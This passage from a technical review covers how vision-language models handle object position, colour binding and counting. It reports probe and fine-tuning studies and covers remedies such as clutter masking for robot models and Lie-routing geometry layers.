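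Qwen3-VL-8B also differed from the other models in that replacing the strips in its projected picture tokens had no effect, but replacing them from layer 1 of the language model onwards did. Cui and colleagues attribute this to DeepStack, which feeds picture features into the language model at its input and again at deeper layers.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested what each entry point contributes in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. They recoloured one object at a time from red to blue in 64 photographs, which gave 128 edits. One entry point received the recoloured object while the others received the original. If the model answered "blue", its answer matched the edited entry point rather than the others.

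The November 2026 results differ between models with the same basic design. Editing only the main entry, at the language model's input, changed 65% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about the object and 74% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Editing only the later entries changed no answers in either model. In the original DeepStack model, based on Vicuna-7B, editing only the later entries changed 63% of answers, while editing only the main entry changed 5%. DeepStack's later entries contain a higher-resolution view of the picture, whereas Qwen's contain features from earlier stages of the vision encoder. This may explain the different results, but the models were also trained differently, so the cause is uncertain.

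To find out whether an inserted colour belongs to an object or to a set of coordinates, Du and colleagues exchanged the two halves of 64 synthetic pictures. Suppose a circle is on the left and a square on the right. The researchers insert features of a recoloured circle at one of the two places, then ask about both shapes. If the colour goes to whichever object is now at that place, the answers should change as follows:

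| Layout | Features inserted on the left | Features inserted on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Circle left, square right | Mainly the circle's colour | Mainly the square's colour |
| Square left, circle right | Mainly the square's colour | Mainly the circle's colour |

If only the coordinates mattered, the two rows would be the same. Let $R$ be the change in the score for "blue" on the question about the circle, minus the change on the question about the square. The test measures

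$$I=\big[R_{\text{right}}-R_{\text{left}}\big]_{\text{exchanged}}-\big[R_{\text{right}}-R_{\text{left}}\big]_{\text{original}},$$

which is zero if the effect depends only on coordinates. For the later entries of Qwen3-VL-32B, $I$ was 32.0, with a 95% interval of 30.0 to 34.0. (The scores are log odds, so this is a very large effect.) The inserted colour went to the object that now occupied the position, which suggests that these models join a colour to an object partly through their shared location.

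The researchers had faded the scene's own colours to 8% of their strength, which probably made the inserted colour more influential. This would explain why Qwen's later entries had a large effect here but changed no answers about photographs. In another experiment that supports this explanation, later features with the wrong stripe direction changed 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers about the edited object when the main entry was clear, and 81% when it was slightly blurred. The same blur caused no errors when the entries agreed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the change.

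Du and colleagues consider their results compatible with those of Cui and colleagues, because one study changed colours and the other changed order. In Qwen3-VL-8B, colour may depend mostly on the main entry, while order also depends on later entries. Editing an object's position in one entry at a time would test this directly.

### Counts that a probe can recover and the model cannot

A test from October 2026 was harder than judging the order of three squares in a row. It showed models two opposite sides of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured cubes and asked how many cubes there were of each colour. A reply counted as correct only if every number was right. Thirty volunteers answered one question each, and 93.3% of their answers were correct. The best of 16 VLMs, Gemma4-31B, scored 7.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.0% and GPT-5 scored 3.0%.

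Qwen3.5-27B also scored 3.0%. A probe trained on the picture tokens that enter its language model recovered every count on 65.0% of the objects, so much of the information was present at the language model's input.

The results depended on both the type of probe and the amount of training data. The successful probe learned from 800 objects and could give some picture tokens more weight than others. With 200 objects, the same kind of probe recovered 28.0%. A simpler probe that averaged all the tokens in each view recovered 21.0%, even with 800 objects. Averaging discards much of the information about which patch had which colour. A probe may therefore fail because it is too simple or has too few training examples, so failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

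To test whether the model could count colours, the researchers showed it the same blocks as separate flat tiles. Its score rose from 3.0% on the 3D objects to 52.4% on the tiles. Most of the errors on the tiles came from calling one gold block yellow. When either name counted as correct, the model scored 89.8% on the tiles and 6.0% on the 3D objects. Naming colours and counting separate squares were therefore not the main difficulty.

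The tiles changed three things at once: no block hid another, the model no longer had to combine two views, and the blocks had a different layout. Combining the views may be a large part of the problem, because the model's average count was 11.5 blocks for the tiles but 14.9 for the 3D objects, which actually averaged 11.4. It may have counted blocks twice when they appeared in both views, although the researchers did not test this. Spreading the blocks out in 3D so that one view shows them all would remove the occlusion and the second view but keep the 3D rendering. Showing the flat tiles in two overlapping pictures would test how well the model combines views when no blocks are hidden.

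Fine-tuning the language model on the same 800 objects, without changing the vision encoder or projector, also raised its score on the 3D objects from 3.0% to 68.6%. The higher score is a fairer comparison with the probe, which had also learned the task from those objects. The original gap of 62 points therefore reflects both a failure to use available information and a lack of training on this task.

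But the fine-tuned model did not reliably use its new counting skill to answer a closely related question, which colours were most common. It was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% when it received its own counts as text. Even for objects whose colours it had all counted correctly, it was right only 40.8% of the time from the pictures, compared with 99.4% from the written counts. The model could therefore compare the counts once they were in the prompt.

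### Lost, unused or wrongly bound

A model can get a layout question wrong because the encoder loses the information, because the language model receives the information but doesn't use it, or because it attaches the information to the wrong object.

Information loss in the encoder can't explain most of Qwen3.5-27B's errors on the blocks, since a probe could recover the counts after the encoder had finished. The probe failed on 35% of the block objects, though, and some of those counts may be missing. Encoder loss may matter more in other models. Pixtral seems to get little order information from its encoder, and Chew and colleagues argue that CLIP loses off-centre objects when it forms its summary of the image.

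*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, August 2026) provides evidence that information can be present in a model before it affects the answer. Wang and Xu asked ten open VLMs which quarter of a photograph contained an object. For each quarter, they averaged the activations at the object's name. They then pushed a model from one quarter towards another by adding five times the difference between the two averages.

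The change had almost no effect in the earliest layers. In later layers it switched answers more often than a random change of the same size did, by up to 32.5 percentage points in Janus-Pro-7B and up to 8.9 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Wang and Xu conclude that the position is available well before it influences the answer. However, they rely on an earlier study, not a new probe, for evidence that it is present in early layers.

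The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. It nearly disappeared in eight of the ten models after "Let's think step by step", but was present in all ten when the prompt asked them to describe where they saw the object. Timing may explain part of this difference, because Wang and Xu measured the preference among the answer letters immediately after the prompt, when a model that reasons first isn't about to give a letter. In three models they also measured it just before the answer, and there the change raised the intended letter's score. But timing can't explain all of the difference, because the prompt that asked for a description also delays the answer.

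Wrong binding is harder to demonstrate. The strip experiment shows that a model will give the wrong square's colour if researchers swap its position information, but not that natural errors arise this way. The wrong answer itself can help to identify the cause of a natural error. Suppose the left square is red and the right one is blue. A model that answers "blue" when asked about the left square may have retrieved a real colour from the wrong place. An answer of "yellow", which is nowhere in the picture, would suggest a different fault.

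A model can also connect correct information to the wrong answer. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, found this with questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's point of view. They compared a probe with the model's own answers, then replaced the picture with a plain grey one. The June 2026 results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent, with 50% expected from guessing, were:

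| Direction | Probe | Model with the picture | Model with a grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model clearly uses the picture to tell left from right, since its accuracy falls to chance without it. It does worse on front and behind with the picture than without it, so it must be using something in the picture, but in a way that tends to produce the opposite answer. Liao and colleagues report the same overall pattern across capable models in a set of 14, with the front-behind reversal appearing as models get larger.

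The result for above and below shows that a successful probe isn't evidence that a model uses the information. The probe was most accurate on this direction, yet the picture made no difference to the model's accuracy. Strengthening the relevant activations raised accuracy by about 21 points with the real picture and 19 points with the grey one, so at most a small part of the gain came from recovering unused visual information.

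The probe can reach 94% accuracy only if the model's activations differ between the two kinds of question. Liao and colleagues attribute its success to a readable habit of answering "above", but a constant habit wouldn't produce that difference. The difference could come from the picture, which would mean the model has visual information it doesn't use. It could also come from the objects' names, since a ceiling lamp is usually above a table. Training the probe on activations from grey pictures would show how much of its accuracy comes from the question alone.

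## What has been tried to make models less sensitive

Researchers have tried to make models less sensitive to object placement through more training, different inputs and different architectures. More training may fix the error if a model's activations contain an object's position but the model doesn't use it. If the position never reaches the language model, the input or architecture may have to change.

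A retrained model may pass the test that revealed its weakness only because it memorised the failures included in its training data. A new search for failures in the retrained model is a fairer test of the remedy.

### Training on the adversary's scenes

Mouselinos and colleagues retrained RN, the relation network, after adding scenes rearranged by their adversary to its training data. RN became only marginally more robust, and its accuracy on ordinary CLEVR scenes fell slightly. They give no figures and don't specify whether they trained a new adversary against the retrained network.

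A marginal gain is plausible if training on one bad layout does little to correct the network's errors on others. Suppose the network answers a question wrongly in 1,000 layouts and the adversary finds ten. Training may correct all ten, so retesting on them would show no errors, but a new adversary could still find the other 990. This training also takes a lot of computation, because the adversary has to learn separately for each set of questions and Blender has to render every valid scene it proposes.

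### How many layouts a network has to see

Mouselinos and colleagues also tested how well networks generalise when their training data covers a known share of all possible layouts. They built small datasets with every arrangement of the same objects on a 7 by 7 grid, which gives 2,401 scenes for two objects and 117,649 for three. A third dataset also had 117,649 scenes, because one of its four objects stayed in place. Some questions required one reasoning step and others required two, and one set mixed both kinds. The team trained RN, FiLM and TbD on a share of the layouts and tested them on the rest, using ten random splits.

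As the number of objects and the variety of questions grew, the networks needed more training examples to approach 100% accuracy on the unseen layouts. The variety of questions had the larger effect. The experiment varied the percentage of layouts used for training, so "more training examples" presumably means a higher percentage of layouts.

Even a constant percentage would soon become impractical as objects are added. One percent of the layouts is 24 scenes for two objects, 1,176 for three and about 800 trillion for ten. A network can be accurate on average with far fewer scenes, since MDETR reached 99.7% on CLEVR, which has only 100,000 images. But covering more layouts is a slow way to remove the last errors. The grid experiment also measured average accuracy, so even a network close to 100% could have layouts it gets wrong, which an adversary could find.

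These results may not apply to large pretrained models. RN, FiLM and TbD had to learn the whole task from a few thousand similar pictures, but a VLM has already learned from a huge number of images and texts and may need only a few examples to adapt. Mouselinos and colleagues suggest that learning from real-world, multimodal data could be more efficient.

### Teaching current models where an object is

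Pretrained models can learn at least one simple spatial task from very few generated pictures. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (November 2025) reused the 9 by 9 grid from their CIVET study and asked models which of nine regions contained an object. The correct answer changes when the object moves to another region, so training on this task should make a model follow the object's position rather than ignore it.

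Fine-tuning on 1,296 pictures, each showing a single shape on a black background, raised the accuracy of all five models to at least 96%. The best model had scored 67% before fine-tuning. The test pictures covered every cell and used combinations of colour and shape absent from training. Most models were close to their final accuracy after about 130 training pictures.

The harder test was whether the models could also locate objects in COCO photographs. Rizzoli and colleagues compared the generated pictures with two sets of real training photographs, a balanced set of about the same size and the full COCO training set of 161,000 questions. Accuracy on the COCO test questions, in percent, was:

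| Model | Before | Generated pictures | Balanced COCO set | Full COCO set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 43 | 67 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45 | 65 | 64 | 26 |
| Molmo | 37 | 58 | 45 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 39 | 60 | 61 | 20 |
| CLIP | 22 | 22 | 36 | 36 |

The paper's abstract emphasises that training on the generated pictures worked better than training on the full COCO set, but the full set is a weak baseline. Training on it made four of the five models worse and left two of them below the 11% expected from guessing, so it probably damaged something more basic than their ability to judge position. Compared with the balanced photographs, the generated pictures gave clearly better results for Molmo, clearly worse results for LLaVA-NeXT and CLIP, and about equal results for the other two. Their main advantage is that they are cheap and nobody has to label them.

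Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer key's definition of "centre", which is broader than the one many people in the CIVET study used. The fine-tuned models' near-perfect scores on the generated pictures show that they learned the key's boundaries, and the COCO test uses the same boundaries.

The generated test set covers 48 objects in all 81 cells, so it should miss few failures on scenes with one object. Neither this set nor the photographs can show what happens when other objects move, because the generated scenes contain only one object and the layouts in the photographs are fixed.

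### Gains on other benchmarks

Other teams have trained VLMs on more complex scenes. The survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAT, a set of 175,000 questions about 22,000 simulated indoor scenes. Training LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Video on SAT greatly improved their accuracy on existing benchmarks with still scenes. But the survey warns that training on large synthetic datasets can cause overfitting.

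Gains from training are more convincing when the test differs from the training data. In *GRAID* (2025), 200 training steps raised Llama 3.2 Vision 11B's accuracy from 31% to 80.7% on new questions from the same dataset. The paper also reports a gain on a second set of photographs, but the same method generated the questions for both sets. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because its trained Qwen3-VL-4B improved on five spatial benchmarks not used in training. Neither study trained on rearranged scenes, and higher benchmark accuracy doesn't show that a model's answers depend less on irrelevant changes of layout.

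As of early 2026, models with specialised spatial training still did worse than people. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested general-purpose and specialised spatial models on realistic scenes. When the models had to answer in their own words, GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 40.9%, compared with 64.9% for people. All the specialised models scored lower than GPT-5-mini.

Two projects from November 2026 train models directly on changes of layout. *FlowBench* has 420,000 training questions built from about 10,000 generated houses. Many of the questions are about hypothetical changes, and its simulated test uses 120 separate scenes. *CST-Bench* asks how relations in a photograph would change if, for example, two objects traded places. It keeps every variant of a test image out of the training data. Otherwise, a model could memorise during training that a particular cup is left of a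 particular plate, then answer a test question about swapping them by reversing that relation.

A model trained on one skill can also fail a closely related question about the same scene, as the model that learned to count coloured blocks did.

### Removing irrelevant objects from a robot's view

A robot can't be distracted by an object that its controlling model never sees. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, therefore removed irrelevant objects from the camera images. (Viewpoint imagination, the remedy for hidden targets, also changes a robot's input, but by adding a generated view.)

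The first experiments showed that some VLAs follow instructions poorly after ordinary fine-tuning. The table held a single object, such as a ketchup bottle, and the robot was asked for a different one, such as mustard. The robot should have done nothing, but π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 picked up the wrong object, often in more than 75% of attempts.

Their system, OBEYED-VLA, prepares the images in four steps:

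1. A segmentation network outlines the objects seen by two cameras, one looking over the robot's shoulder and one on its wrist.
2. A program puts a number on each outlined object in the first camera's image. Qwen3-VL-8B then picks the numbers of the objects that the task requires, such as the ketchup and the bin.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B compares close-ups of those objects with the wrist image and finds the same objects there.
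4. Another network estimates how far away everything is. The program keeps the estimates for the chosen objects and blanks out the rest.

The robot model receives these masked depth images instead of ordinary images, so the colours and textures of the chosen objects disappear too. Vo and colleagues used the masked images to fine-tune π0 and π0-FAST on 2,000 demonstrations, 250 for each of eight grocery items. Each demonstration had only one item on the table, next to the bin. For comparison, they fine-tuned π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on the same demonstrations with ordinary images.

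They then ran 100 trials per setting on a real robot arm, placing the objects at random. With only the target on the table, every model succeeded at least 80% of the time. With more objects, the ordinary models' success rates fell below 10%. Both masked versions stayed above 90% with one extra object and around 80% with seven. When the requested object was missing, the masked versions correctly refrained from grasping in about 95% of trials, compared with about 40% for π0.5 and 10 to 15% for the other models.

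Another experiment changed one part of the system at a time. π0's success rates, in percent, were:

| Input to π0 | Clutter of familiar objects | "Left", "middle" or "right" object | Clutter of new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Masked colour, cameras handled separately | 71 | 37 | 57 |
| Masked colour, objects matched across cameras | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Masked depth, cameras handled separately | 69 | 43 | 69 |
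| Masked depth, objects matched across cameras | 85 | 73 | 78 |

Masking accounts for most of the improvement in cluttered scenes. Matching objects across the cameras matters most for instructions such as "place the left object in the bin", probably because it's unclear from the wrist camera alone which object is meant. Depth seems to help with new objects, but if these settings also had 100 trials each, a gap of 8 or 12 points could be due to chance.

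The ordinary models did so badly partly because their training demonstrations had only one object on the table, so a model could match every demonstration by grasping that object without using the instruction. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, whose training scenes had more than one object, added objects lowered π0's success only slightly. Vo and colleagues didn't fine-tune an ordinary model on cluttered demonstrations, so their results show that masking can make up for missing training data, but not that it works better than collecting the data.

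Masking also slows the robot down. Each decision takes 0.78 seconds instead of 0.15, and Qwen3-VL-8B runs on two additional graphics cards. Vo and colleagues reduced the delay by estimating depth in parallel and identifying the objects again only when the scene changed. A complete task then took 29.8 seconds on average, compared with 26.5 for ordinary π0. The robot model also can't see the masked objects, including any that the arm might hit.

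The system depends on accurate outlines. In dense clutter, one outline may cover two neighbouring objects, and the target's outline may include whatever partly hides it. Vo and colleagues do not report searching for layouts that cause such errors. Random placement already finds failures easily, since the masked versions failed in about a fifth of the most cluttered trials, but a search could identify which arrangements are responsible.

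### Adjusting picture features to the camera's viewpoint

The third option is to change the model itself. The correction for CLIP's centre bias did this without any training, by reweighting the network's attention. When the camera moves, a model's response to an object can also weaken or shift to irrelevant parts of the picture. To address this, *Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust 3D Understanding* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds layers that learn to adjust the picture features to the camera's viewpoint.

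The 3D information comes from VGGT, a pretrained network that estimates the structure of a scene from several ordinary pictures. An earlier model, VG LLM, simply adds VGGT's features to the picture features at each position in the image. Lie routing adds a third term:

$$F_{\text{out}}=F_{\text{picture}}+F_{\text{geometry}}+\gamma\odot\Delta.$$

To compute $\Delta$, the model projects the picture features and divides the result into groups of three numbers. It treats each group as a vector $v$ in 3D space. From the geometry features it predicts another vector, $\omega$, which sets the axis and amount of a rotation. The change that this rotation makes to $v$ is

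$$c=\frac{\omega\times v+\tfrac12\,\omega\times(\omega\times v)}{1+\tfrac14\lVert\omega\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if $v=(1,0,0)$ and $\omega=(0,0,\tfrac23)$, then $c=(-0.2,\,0.6,\,0)$ and the rotated vector is $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, which still has length 1. These vectors are internal features and don't correspond to directions in the room. The model converts the changes to all the vectors back into picture features to get $\Delta$, and $\gamma$ controls how much of $\Delta$ to apply. Because $\gamma$ starts at about 0.02, training begins with almost no rotation. The method's name comes from Lie groups, the mathematics of continuous transformations such as rotations.

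In November 2026, Yi and colleagues reported a comparison of Lie routing with VG LLM on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about indoor videos. Both methods used the same training data and underlying model in each comparison. With Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.05 million training examples, Lie routing raised the average score from 60.6 to 62.8. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 297,000 examples, it raised the score from 50.6 to 52.4, and the gain was nearly the same in three training runs. These improvements are modest. SenseNova-SI, which is also based on Qwen3-VL-8B but was trained on 8 million examples, scores 64.8.

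The gain was larger on ScanRefer, where a model draws a 3D box around an object described in words. The share of boxes that overlapped enough with the correct one rose from 57.6% to 64.6%. Replacing the rotation with an unrestricted matrix gave 57.9%, and predicting the rotation from the picture features instead of the geometry gave 59.6%. The improvement therefore seems to depend on both the rotation and the 3D information, not just on the extra layers.

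Yi and colleagues then gave both models fewer frames from the same videos. Under a stricter overlap requirement, accuracy on ScanRefer, in percent, was:

| Frames | VG LLM | Lie routing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.9 | 57.2 |
| 16 | 48.3 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On this task, Lie routing made the model more accurate but not much less sensitive to missing views. With three-quarters of the frames missing, it still scored higher than VG LLM, but its score fell by 7.9 points, compared with 8.2 for VG LLM.

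Lie routing also tolerated moderate damage to the geometry features. On the same measure, random noise lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 55.9%, and removing 30% of the geometry tokens lowered it to 54.8%. Yi and colleagues report no such test for VG LLM, so it isn't clear whether the rotation increases or reduces this tolerance. Random noise is also a mild test. Nobody searched for the most harmful errors, and VGGT's real errors may be systematic, such as placing a wall at the wrong distance in every frame.

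The new layers add 51 to 67 million weights, under 1% of the size of the language models. For the smaller experiments, training took 9 to 12 hours on eight H100 graphics cards. Using the model also requires running VGGT, although VG LLM has the same requirement.

The training questions may limit what any such architecture can achieve. *Render to Reason* (2026) found that adding geometry features and training on standard spatial questions barely helped with questions that required several steps. According to the paper, models can answer many standard questions from ordinary picture features and language patterns, so they don't learn to use the geometry. To address this, it adds a training task in which the model predicts what the scene would contain from a new viewpoint.

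The evaluations of Lie routing mainly use static indoor scenes in which only the camera moves. If a chair moves while the camera stays still, the geometry features should change near the chair, but the method has no explicit way to represent a shift in position. *Same Space or Not*, where a model must find the one view in which an object has moved, would be a suitable test because it combines camera and object movement.
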